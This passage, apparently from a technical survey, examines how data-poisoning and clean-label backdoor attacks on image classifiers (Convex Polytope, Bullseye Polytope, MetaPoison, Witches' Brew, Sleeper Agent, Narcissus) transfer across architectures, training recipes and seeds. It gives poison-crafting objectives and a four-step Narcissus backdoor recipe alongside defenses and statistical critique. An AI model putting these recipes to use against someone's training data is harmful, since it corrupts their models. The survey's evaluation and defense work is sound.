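minimize Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²,

where fᵢ is the feature extractor of surrogate i, and its weights cᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. The attacker adjusts both the poisons and the weights, within a limit on how far any pixel can change. The division keeps a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. Zhu and colleagues also switched off random neurons in the surrogates at each step, a technique called dropout, which gave the attacker many slightly different networks without the memory cost of storing them.

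The Convex Polytope and feature collision attacks used the same 18 surrogates, three of each of six architectures, all trained on CIFAR-10. The victims used frozen feature extractors trained on the same images, with new last layers trained on 500 more. In each attack, five of those 500 were poisons, pictures of ships altered to make the model classify one particular frog as a ship. Six of the eight victims shared an architecture with some of the surrogates, but ResNet18 and DenseNet121 did not. Against most of the victims, Convex Polytope succeeded on close to half or more of the 50 frogs, while feature collision never succeeded on more than half against any victim.

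When the victim retrained every layer, poisons built on the last layer's features almost never worked. The success rate was zero on ResNet50, which was among the surrogate architectures, and highest on ResNet18, which was not. Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher rate on ResNet18 to its weaker generalization, which made it less likely to classify the frog correctly despite the poisons. An attack designed to transfer can therefore fail even when the attacker knows the victim's architecture.

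Surrounding the target at several layers worked much better. With 12 surrogates of four architectures, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on new networks of those four architectures. It still did poorly on GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates'.

### Why the center helps

Once the target is just inside the group of poisons, the Convex Polytope objective is zero and the attacker has no reason to move it further in. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix this by making all the weights equal:

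minimize Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖².

The objective is now zero only if the target is at the poisons' average.

An example with a single feature shows the difference between Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope. Suppose two poisons have the values 0 and 10, and the target has the value 1. Convex Polytope stops there, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give exactly 1. Bullseye Polytope keeps adjusting the poisons until the target is midway between them, for example with poisons at −4 and 6. If the victim's extractor lowers the target's value by 2 relative to the poisons, the target moves to −1, which is well inside the range from −4 to 6 but outside the range from 0 to 10, so Convex Polytope's guarantee no longer holds.

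Aghakhani and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from centering the target or just from fixing the weights in advance. They compared equal weights with nine sets of unequal ones. The attack generally did better with more even weights, especially on architectures missing from the surrogates. This is good evidence for the geometric explanation.

In the setup of Zhu and colleagues, centering improved success by about 7 percentage points on average when the extractor stayed frozen. When the victim retrained every layer, it added 27 points across eight victims, four of which had architectures missing from the surrogates. The gain was about 24 points on three of those four, but GoogLeNet was again resistant. These gains include the effect of averaging each poison's features over several random dropout patterns. Centering also greatly reduced computation because the attacker no longer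 had to search for the weights. Without the dropout averaging, a full run against frozen extractors took 47 minutes, compared with 1,002 for Convex Polytope.

The attack often failed because clean frogs in the victim's data were close to the target and outweighed the poisons. In shorter runs against frozen extractors, adding poisons raised success from 28% with three to 43% with five and 58% with ten. Allowing larger changes to each pixel made little difference beyond a certain point.

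Bullseye Polytope transferred far less often with only one surrogate. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, which Aghakhani and colleagues extended with more victims, it succeeded 85% of the time on the extractor the attacker held, but only 6–10% of the time on five others, one of which had the same architecture with different weights. The benchmark also used different data and smaller pixel changes, so the number of surrogates may not explain the whole drop.

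### Surrogates at different stages of training

A victim that trains from scratch has no fixed features for the attacker to surround. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, instead simulate a short stretch of training. They take a surrogate, train it for two steps on data that include the poisons, and measure its loss on the target with the attacker's label. They then calculate how each pixel of the poisons affected that loss. The basic update averages the result over 24 surrogates:

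new poisons = old poisons − (β / 24) Σⱼ ∂L(θⱼ)/∂p,

where θⱼ is the set of weights that surrogate j has after the two steps, L is the loss on the target, p is the poisons and β is the step size.

The surrogates range from a network that has barely started training to one that has nearly finished. After each change to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch (a full pass through the data), and those that finish training start again from new random weights. The poisons therefore have to work throughout training and from many starting points.

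Poisons made with a single surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with the size of the ensemble until it leveled off at around 24 surrogates. Restarting the surrogates from new weights raised success from 51% to 60%.

Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and trained the victims from scratch. When victim and surrogates shared an architecture, success ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. They then tested transfer between a small convolutional network, VGG13 and ResNet20, building each set of poisons on an ensemble of 24 surrogates with the same architecture. Poisons built on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two, but poisons built on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because their VGG13 lacked batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal numbers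 during training. They advise attackers to use the strongest architecture available.

They also tested the ResNet20 poisons on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing its architecture or settings. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of attacks succeeded, but this estimate is based on only a handful of successes among 20 trained models. The researchers uploaded the whole dataset themselves, so the attacker knew the clean data but not the model or the training recipe.

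### Matching the target's gradient

MetaPoison has to calculate through simulated training steps for every surrogate, which is slow. *Witches' Brew* replaces this with a comparison of two gradients. Let gₜ be the gradient, with respect to the network's weights, of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. Let gₚ be the sum of the corresponding gradients for the poisons, each with its own correct label. Geiping and colleagues choose the poisons that minimize

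1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖),

which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

A training step of size α on the poisons changes the weights by −αgₚ. To a first approximation, the loss on the target then changes by

−α (gₜ · gₚ) = −α ‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between gₜ and gₚ. If the cosine is positive, learning the correct labels of the poisons also teaches the model the wrong label for the target. This cosine compares two gradients inside one network, whereas the gradient alignment of Demontis and colleagues compares the surrogate with the victim. For the poison to transfer, the gradients of the poisons and the target must also point in similar directions in the victim.

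Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss on the target keeps falling if the training steps are small enough and the victim's whole training gradient, clean data included, has a positive cosine with gₜ throughout training. The proof doesn't guarantee that a real attack will work, because the attacker optimizes the cosine at only one set of weights. But when they measured the average cosine in a poisoned ResNet-18, it stayed positive throughout training.

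The experiments on Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark used CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned and victim models trained from scratch. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding three more copies of ResNet-18 did not improve the attack on VGG11, while using a mixed ensemble raised its success from 8% to 35%. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, the mixed ensemble included two VGG11 networks, so the 35% does not show transfer to an unseen architecture. In this table, only the MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 results in the first two rows test the attack on unseen architectures.

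The method is fast enough for ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. An attacker can download a trained network as the surrogate and make the poisons in less than four hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 days.

They also tried to make Google Cloud AutoML label one target image, an otter, as a Labrador retriever. They built the poisons on ResNet-18, altered 0.1% of the images and allowed larger pixel changes than in their other ImageNet tests. Labrador retriever was the service's top guess in one of five training runs and among its top five in all of them. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%, and the result may not apply to other targets. Like the *MetaPoison* test, this one shows that an attack on a hidden system can succeed but gives little idea of how often.

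### Hidden triggers and surrogate retraining

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses gradient matching to plant a backdoor. The trigger is a small colorful patch that the attacker adds to images when the model is in use, but never to the training data. To make the poisons, the attacker adds the patch to many images of one class, such as dogs, and calculates the average gradient that would make the model call them cats. The attacker then alters ordinary cat pictures so that their training gradient points in the same direction.

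The attacker also starts from the cat pictures with the largest gradients and retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while making the poisons. Without retraining, the attacker would optimize the poisons for a network trained only on clean data, but the victim trains on the poisons too. On ResNet-18 victims with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the basic attack succeeded 34% of the time. Retraining alone raised this to 59%, choosing the pictures by gradient alone raised it to 63%, and doing both raised it to 85%.

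These figures are for victims with the surrogate's architecture. Poisons built on one ResNet-18, with both improvements, succeeded only 29% of the time on MobileNet-V2 and 32% on VGG11. Souri and colleagues then tried ensembles without retraining:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two MobileNet-V2s and two ResNet-34s | 70% | Not tested | 46% |
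| Four networks of the two architectures that differ from the victim's | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Two networks of each of the three architectures | 68% | 67% | 85% |

The last two rows give a direct estimate of how much attack success drops when the victim's architecture is missing from the ensemble. The drop is 5 points for ResNet-18, 25 for MobileNet-V2 and 30 for VGG11. Some of the drop may come from using four surrogates instead of six. In a separate test with copies of ResNet-18, increasing the number of surrogates from two to four raised success from 65% to 75%.

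Even the lowest success rate on a held-out architecture, 42%, is high for an attacker who doesn't know the architecture. But the surrogates were trained on the victim's own clean images, and Souri and colleagues warn that success varies a lot between pairs of classes. The attack works on almost every triggered image for some pairs and on few for others.

Their results also make it harder to say which architecture is the best surrogate. A VGG11 surrogate gave 57% success on a ResNet-18 victim, while a ResNet-18 surrogate gave 32% on VGG11. In *MetaPoison*, however, ResNet poisons transferred better to VGG than VGG poisons did to ResNet. The two studies used different attacks and different versions of these networks, so both results may be right, but an attacker can't rely on a rule such as "use a ResNet".

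### Attacks on overall accuracy

The choice of surrogate also affects how well availability attacks transfer. Lu and colleagues report that poisons built on a convolutional network affected other models, while those built on logistic regression or a small neural network barely did. An evaluator who tries only a simple surrogate could conclude too quickly that an availability attack doesn't transfer.

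Transfer is only part of the difficulty. When Huang and colleagues adapted MetaPoison to lower overall accuracy, it raised the victim model's error by only a few percentage points.

### What an evaluator should vary

An evaluator can learn most by changing one property of the ensemble at a time. Comparing one surrogate with several of the same architecture shows whether the attack depends on one network's random weights. Comparing those several with an equal number of networks from different families shows whether it depends on the architecture. Replacing any surrogates from the victim's family with an equal number from other families shows what the attacker loses by not knowing the victim's family. None of the studies above made all of these comparisons with the same attack and the same number of surrogates.

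The evaluator should hold out whole families of architectures, because networks with different names can have very similar designs. In the second table, the first ensemble's attack succeeded 70% of the time on ResNet-18, but the ensemble contained two ResNet-34s, which are deeper versions of the same design. The attack succeeded 46% of the time on VGG11, and no network in the ensemble was from VGG11's family. The surrogates in the Convex Polytope experiments likewise included ResNet50, which is from the same family as the "unseen" ResNet18.

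An evaluator should test each architecture family as the victim and report each result separately. The first row for *Witches' Brew* averages about 30%, but the results were 45% on ResNet-18 and 8% on VGG11. The evaluator also needs many targets, since Huang and colleagues found that success varied widely between airplane pictures even when the poisons came from the same class.

Apart from Google's service, whose architecture is hidden, every victim of the targeted and backdoor attacks above was a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them. Success on a held-out convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a vision transformer. An evaluator whose own model is a transformer should craft the poisons using surrogates that include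 no transformers, then test them on a transformer.

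## Changing the victim's training recipe and random seed

An attacker who guesses the architecture correctly still has to guess how the victim will train it. The victim's augmentation, regularization and optimizer can each weaken a poison, and an attacker who guesses the whole recipe still won't know the random seed. Many published success rates were measured with recipes that favored the attacker, and some are based on too few independent trials to be strong evidence of how the attack would perform with other seeds.

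### A retest of four attacks

Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created four published attacks as faithfully as they could, then changed parts of each experiment to see which parts the attack's success depended on. Two were targeted attacks, feature collision and Convex Polytope. The other two were backdoors with correctly labeled poisons, the clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor. The clean-label backdoor distorts pictures to make their real content harder to learn, then adds a small trigger, while the hidden-trigger backdoor uses feature collision to make ordinary pictures resemble pictures with the trigger.

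The original tests ran 30 trials per experiment for feature collision and 50 for Convex Polytope, always on the same pretrained models and mostly with one pair of classes. The retest ran 100 randomized trials for most settings.

| Change to the original setup | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
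| Normalization and augmentation, with Adam | 42% | 37% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Normalization and augmentation, with SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Victim's architecture unlike the surrogate's | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |

Normalization rescales each color channel's pixel values to a standard range. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, whereas Adam adapts the step size to each weight. The augmentation consisted of horizontal flips and random crops, which most people who train image classifiers use anyway.

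For some attacks, the SGD row reflects several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. The cause is clearest for the hidden-trigger backdoor. Its original setup already used normalization and SGD, so augmentation alone seems to account for the fall from 69% to 11%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues say that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their results support this for Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD. Feature collision did slightly better with SGD, though the difference could be due to chance.

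The original victims were also less accurate than the classifiers practitioners normally deploy. The small network in the feature-collision test classified 74% of clean test images correctly. Adding normalization and augmentation raised its accuracy to 82%, and using SGD as well raised it to 86%. A model that recognizes the target more reliably is probably harder to mislead, regardless of what the attacker knows about it.

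The two architecture rows help distinguish a victim that is hard to poison from poisons that fail to transfer. In the first row, the attacker apparently built the poisons on a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the victim, and feature collision still succeeded only 4% of the time. It did no worse in the second row, where the poisons were built on the original small network. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% in the first row and to 2% in the second. Most of the drop in both attacks therefore came from changing the victim, and much less came from the attacker not knowing the victim's architecture.

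For Convex Polytope in the test with augmentation and SGD, the main text gives 19.09%, but the appendix gives 12%. The conference proceedings version has the same mismatch. The 12% figure is more likely to be right, since 100 trials can only produce whole percentages.

The retest by Schwarzschild and colleagues doesn't support one of their criticisms of the earlier work. They say that success changes dramatically when the classes are chosen at random, but both attacks succeeded more often on random pairs than on the original ones. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time on random pairs and 80% on the original pairs, and Convex Polytope succeeded 88% and 83% of the time, respectively.

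### The standardized benchmark

The same study built a benchmark that applies one set of rules to every attack. Targets and base images come from a fixed random list, and attacks may change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. All victims are trained with SGD, normalization, flips and crops, and the attacker has one ResNet-18.

In the first part of the benchmark, the victim freezes a feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 other classes, and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. In the second part, the victim trains from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. These are the results:

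| Attack | Frozen extractor, held by the attacker | Frozen extractor of another architecture | ResNet-18 trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 3% |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 45% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 0% |

Witches' Brew also succeeded 25% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, with both victims again trained from scratch. An unfamiliar extractor cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate tenfold, the largest such drop in the table. The clean-label backdoor, designed for victims that train from scratch, did not show this drop, but only because it hardly worked on either kind of victim.

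Attacks that do badly in this setting may do well in others. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials against a VGG16 trained from scratch, and Witches' Brew in 32%. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the two attacks differ by three successes.

The benchmark results differ between copies. The appendix gives lower figures than the main text for four attacks with frozen extractors, such as 16% instead of 22% for feature collision. The project page of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues gives feature collision a 32% success rate on unfamiliar TinyImageNet extractors, while the paper gives 2%. The figures for Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew match in all of these places.

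A larger budget and a mixed set of surrogates can make up for much of what the attacker doesn't know. With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 69% of the time on the black-box victims when the surrogates had several architectures, compared with 17% when there was only one surrogate. But the dataset has only 250 images per class, and the poisons normally all come from one class, so this attacker would have altered every image in that class. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even 25 poisons a large number. When they searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the biggest single source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results.

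### How the recipe weakens a poison

Augmentation changes the poison after the attacker has made it. In the earlier dog-and-fish example, with features 2 apart and last-layer weights of length 0.5, a score of 3 for the poison guaranteed at least 2 for the fish. Suppose a random crop moves the poison's features by 8. The cropped poison and the fish can then be up to 10 apart, so their scores can differ by up to 5. If the cropped poison scores 3, the fish may score −2 and still be classified as a fish.

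Cropping and flipping affect a trigger more obviously. The clean-label backdoor's trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the bottom right corner. A crop can remove some or all of the patch, and a flip moves it to the left during training, while the attacker's test image still has it on the right. This may be why the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 1%.

Regularization limits how far a few examples can move the model. Suppose the trainer of the midpoint classifier adds a penalty for moving the mean of class A away from last month's value, which was 0. With *n* clean points averaging 0, a poison at *p* and a penalty of strength λ, the mean m minimizes

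(a₁ − m)² + … + (aₙ − m)² + (*p* − m)² + λm²,

which gives

m = *p* / (*n* + 1 + λ).

With 9 clean points and λ = 10, the poison at 12 moves the mean to 0.6 and the threshold to 5.3, so the attack on the input at 5.5 fails. The penalty has the same effect as ten extra clean points. An attacker who knows λ can succeed by putting the poison above 20, where an outlier filter is more likely to catch it.

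Trainers often choose the penalty strength λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples. If the poison lowers accuracy and the held-out examples are clean, the trainer will tend to choose a stronger penalty than they would have without the attack. An experiment that fixes λ can then overstate the damage from an availability attack. A targeted attack causes too few errors to influence the choice much. The retest provides no evidence on this because all its networks used the same penalty on large weights.

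The optimizer can limit a single example's influence more directly. DP-SGD, a version of SGD designed to protect privacy, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length C and adds random noise to the result. If 1% of a batch is poison, the poisons can contribute at most 0.01 × C to the average gradient. Shortening has no effect on poisons whose gradients are no longer than C, so only the noise can counter them.

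Switching from Adam to SGD probably works differently. In their tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope, Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the optimizer used in pretraining, before any poison entered the data. SGD therefore could not have limited the poison's effect directly, and the change must have acted through the feature extractor that pretraining produced.

### Stronger augmentation and attackers who expect it

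Flips and crops did much less to stop Witches' Brew, a newer attack than the four in the retest. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova et al., 2020) trained ResNet-18 victims from scratch with flips and crops, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. The attacker could poison 1% of CIFAR-10 and change each pixel by up to 16 out of 255, twice the benchmark's limit.

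They then tried stronger augmentation. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% frog and 30% deer gets a label that is 70% "frog" and 30% "deer". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights their labels by area. Cutout blacks out a rectangle, and MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

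Borgnia and colleagues describe a successful targeted attack as gerrymandering, in which the network learns to mislabel a small, irregular region around the target while still labeling nearby images correctly. The argument for mixup is that it trains the network to change its output gradually between any two images, which makes such a region harder to form.

They tested each recipe against the ordinary attack and against an adaptive one, in which the attacker trained the surrogate with the same augmentation or noise as the victim.

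| Victim's training | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, little noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

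The paper's title is overstated when the attacker expects the augmentation. The adaptive attack succeeded at least 60% of the time against every recipe that kept accuracy above 91%. The recipes that brought its success rate below 60% lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points. The results still show that a recipe the attacker hasn't planned for can stop many attacks, but they don't cover the case where the attacker plans for mixup and the victim uses CutMix.

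Borgnia and colleagues think CutMix holds up better than mixup against the adaptive attack because the attacker can't predict where the rectangle will fall, whereas mixup leaves the whole altered image in the blend. The explanation is plausible, but each figure is an average over only 20 runs. The standard error at 45% is 11 percentage points, so even the rise from 45% to 72% under mixup could be partly chance. Some figures, such as 77%, aren't possible shares of 20 single runs, so the paper may not fully describe its trials.

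CutMix defended against backdoors better than mixup did. When a 4 × 4 trigger appeared on every training image of one class, CutMix reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 36%, while mixup left it at 100%. CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%, presumably because the network could no longer recognize the class by the trigger alone. When the trigger appeared on 10% of the class's images, the success rate fell from 57% to 42% with mixup and to 23% with CutMix. These figures are averages of four runs.

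Augmentation doesn't always help against backdoors. *Active Poisoning* (2024) tested it on models that classify recordings of brain activity. Adding noise, rescaling the signals, shifting their frequencies or weakening some channels generally had no significant effect on the backdoors. But the models trained on the original poisoned recordings as well as the altered ones, so the trigger remained intact in part of the training data. With cropping or CutMix, the altered image replaces the original for that pass.

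Other training settings can also help or hurt the attacker. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studies a method that teaches an image generator a new concept from example pictures. A higher learning rate improved results on clean pictures but worsened them with two of the three poisons tested. Very low learning rates and short training limited both learning of the concept and the poison's effect. A trainer who tunes these settings on clean data may therefore choose ones that also help the attacker.

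### What the seed changes

Even when the attacker knows the whole recipe, the seed affects how close the boundary between two classes is to each target. A poison that moves the boundary by a fixed amount may move it past the target in one run but not in the next, so the same poisoned dataset may work only some of the time, as Geiping and colleagues note.

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) isolates one effect of the seed, the choice of starting weights. Its attack tries to make the victim misclassify one group of inputs. The attack beat label flipping by a large margin when the attacker knew the starting weights. It still beat label flipping when the attacker didn't know them, but it was less effective and its results varied widely between victims. Some starting weights already led to more errors on the chosen group, and those victims needed fewer poisons.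 An attacker who can't choose the seed may therefore need enough poisons for the least favorable starting weights.

The order of the training examples also made some StingRay attacks unpredictable, but for many targets the seed makes little difference. Of the 900 gradient-matching attacks by Xu and colleagues, 59% succeeded with all eight sets of starting weights, so the starting weights could have decided the outcome in at most 41%.

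Xu and colleagues also found a way to predict which targets are vulnerable without attacking them. They train many clean models with different seeds and record how often the models classify an image correctly, counting every epoch of every run:

score = (correct predictions) / (number of runs × number of epochs).

Each CIFAR-10 image's score comes from 4,000 predictions, one per epoch in 100 training runs of 40 epochs. Images that the models nearly always classify correctly score high and are hard to poison, while images whose predicted label keeps changing score low and are easy to poison. For some choices of wrong label, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on high-scoring images and 94% on low-scoring ones. Even 47% is a high rate, but the attacker in these tests knew the data, the architecture and the training procedure.

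A second measure takes account of the label the attacker wants. It is the smallest step size η for which a single gradient step toward that label,

w − ηg,

changes the model's answer, where w is the clean model's weights and g is the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label. A small η means an easy target. Anyone with the clean weights can calculate it, so a developer can use it to decide which inputs need extra protection.

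### Counting the trials

For *N* independent trials with a success rate *p*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*).

A rate of 26% in 100 trials has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 35%. Comparing rates that are close together takes more than 100 trials. For example, Geiping and colleagues report 36% for Witches' Brew on MobileNet-V2, while the benchmark's figure is 25% for the same attack and architecture, each from 100 trials. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven.

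The standard error formula is unreliable when there are very few successes or failures. With fewer than five of either, Schwarzschild and colleagues use the largest standard error the formula can give, which is 5 points for 100 trials. This cautious choice produces odd entries such as 1% plus or minus 5. An exact calculation is more informative. For feature collision on a ResNet-18, which succeeded in 4 of 100 trials, it gives a plausible range of about 1% to 10% for the true success rate.

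Repeated runs can also make a success rate look more precise than it is. Suppose researchers make a set of poisons for each of ten targets and train eight victim models on each set. The attack succeeds in all eight runs for seven targets and in none for the other three, so it succeeds in 56 of 80 runs, or 70%. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 5 points. But the eight runs for each target all agree, so there are effectively only ten observations, and the standard error is about 14 points.

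Real experiments usually fall between these extremes. With *T* targets and *R* runs for each, the variance of the average success rate is

*B*/*T* + *W*/(*TR*),

where *B* is the variance of the success rate between targets and *W* is the average variance between runs on the same target. More runs reduce only the second term. Huang and colleagues found that success depended more on the particular target image than on the pair of classes, so *B* is probably large and extra targets are worth more than extra runs. Xu and colleagues trained 7,200 victims for their 900 attacks, but all the attacks were on the same 100 airplane pictures, and 100 is the better guide to how precise their average is.

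The same reasoning applies to checkpoints. Thirty trials on one pretrained model can show how well the attack works on different targets, but if that model is unusually easy to poison, the attack has an advantage in all thirty. Drawing from ten checkpoints, as in the retest, reduces this risk.

Geiping and colleagues handle the problem correctly in their main CIFAR-10 experiments. They usually make poisons for ten random combinations of target, classes and base images, train eight victims on each poisoned dataset, average the results for each dataset, and calculate the standard error from those ten averages. On ImageNet they train only one victim per dataset, so they can't tell whether another seed would have changed the result.

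Error bars reflect only the variation under the training recipe that the researchers used. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, Witches' Brew succeeded 45% of the time in the benchmark, 79% in tests by Xu and colleagues, and 90% in tests by Borgnia and colleagues. The gap between 45% and 90% is far too large to be due to chance. The benchmark allowed pixel changes only half as large as Borgnia and colleagues did, and it trained victims for 200 epochs, compared with 40 for Xu and colleagues. These differences may explain much of the spread, but none of the three studies varied them one at a time for this attack.

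## When the attacker lacks the victim's clean data

In most of the experiments on architectures, recipes and seeds, the attacker had the victim's own clean images. The seller in the marketplace example lacks those images. They have some photographs from the same site and others from elsewhere, and they don't know how large the company's archive is.

These gaps can affect a poison differently, so it helps to keep them apart. An attacker may have:

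- other examples from the victim's source, but not the ones the victim trains on
- examples of one class and nothing from the others
- only data from a different source

Any of these attackers may also not know how large the clean dataset is.

### From word lists to surrogate datasets

Some attacks need none of the victim's data. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) credits Nelson and colleagues with an early attack on spam filters that used emails full of legitimate words. The attacker can use a list of ordinary words without seeing any of the victim's mail.

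Consider a toy filter that scores each word by

*a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the share of spam that contains the word and *b* is the share of legitimate mail that does. Suppose the filter learns from 1,000 emails of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 2 spam emails and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.002/0.022, or 0.09. If the attacker adds 50 spam emails containing the word, *a* rises to 52/1,050 and the score to 0.71, so "invoice" now counts as a sign of spam. With ten times as much mail of both kinds, the same 50 emails raise the score only to 0.26. This attacker can do without the mail itself but still has to guess how much of it there is.

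An attacker needs actual examples to compute optimized poisons. One survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says that gradient attacks on support vector machines require full knowledge of the victim's training data. Another, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), says that the surrogate dataset suggested by Biggio and colleagues may not be difficult to collect. The attacker can run the same calculation on surrogate data, but the poison may do less damage to the victim.

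Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, describe how an attacker would use surrogate data. The attacker splits the data into two parts that share no examples, trains a surrogate model on one part plus the poisons, and measures the damage on the other. To work out how to adjust a poison, the attacker trains the surrogate for a fixed number of steps and then works backward through them, which avoids solving for the exact end point of training.

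But in that paper's spam and malware experiments, the attacker had the victim's actual training set even when the victim's learning algorithm was hidden, so they don't test an attacker with surrogate data. The spam filters learned from only 100 emails, and poisons making up 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%. A different sample of 100 emails could have led to quite different poisons, so the attack may have benefited a lot from using the same emails as the victim.

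In the StingRay experiments, the attack's success rate against the malware detector fell from 50% to 29% or less when the attacker used similar apps instead of the victim's own.

Having the clean data may sometimes help less in attacks on overall accuracy. Müller and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of small neural networks on seven datasets. Random label flips reduced average accuracy from 96% to 90%, and the back-gradient attack, which used knowledge of both the data and the model, reduced it to 88%. On four of the seven datasets, accuracy was the same after either attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues found a much larger advantage over random flips when they attacked a linear classifier of all ten handwritten digits. Their optimized poisons made up less than 6% of the data and nearly doubled the classifier's error.

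### Narcissus: one class and some public images

Someone who contributes their own photographs to a face recognition system has many examples of one class, but may not know who else is in the dataset. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) tested earlier backdoor attacks using poisoned samples drawn from only some of the classes, and found that the attacks were less successful with fewer classes.

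The task is harder still if the poisons must have correct labels. The network learns little from a trigger on a picture of a bird labeled "bird", because the bird itself already predicts the label. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that simple triggers used this way on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 90% of the time only when they were on about 70% of the bird pictures, or 3,500 images. With that many poisons, the model's accuracy on ordinary bird pictures dropped from 94% to around 85%.

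Their own attack, Narcissus, needed 25 images. It has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on public images of other classes, then briefly fine-tunes it on images of the target class, the one that triggered images should end up in.
2. They search for a single pattern δ that makes the surrogate more confident about every target-class image *x*. In symbols, they minimize Σ L(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*), where *f* is the surrogate, *t* is the target class and L is the loss. The pattern can change each pixel by at most 16 out of 255.
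3. They add the pattern to a few target-class images and leave the labels alone.
4. Once the victim model is in use, they make the pattern three times stronger and add it to any image they want the model to misclassify.

Zeng and colleagues explain that the pattern points toward the inside of the target class. An attacker needs examples from two classes to find the border between them, but the inside of a class depends mainly on that class's own examples.

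The table compares Narcissus with two other attacks that used the same number of poisons, Sleeper Agent and a fixed trigger. The Sleeper Agent attacker had data from every class. The fixed trigger is the kind that Gu and colleagues stamped on mislabeled pictures.

| Victim's data | Poisons | Share of all images | Narcissus | Sleeper Agent | Fixed trigger, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97% | 6% | 88% |
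| PubFig, photographs of 83 celebrities | 3 | 0.024% | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 86% | 4% | 0.4% |

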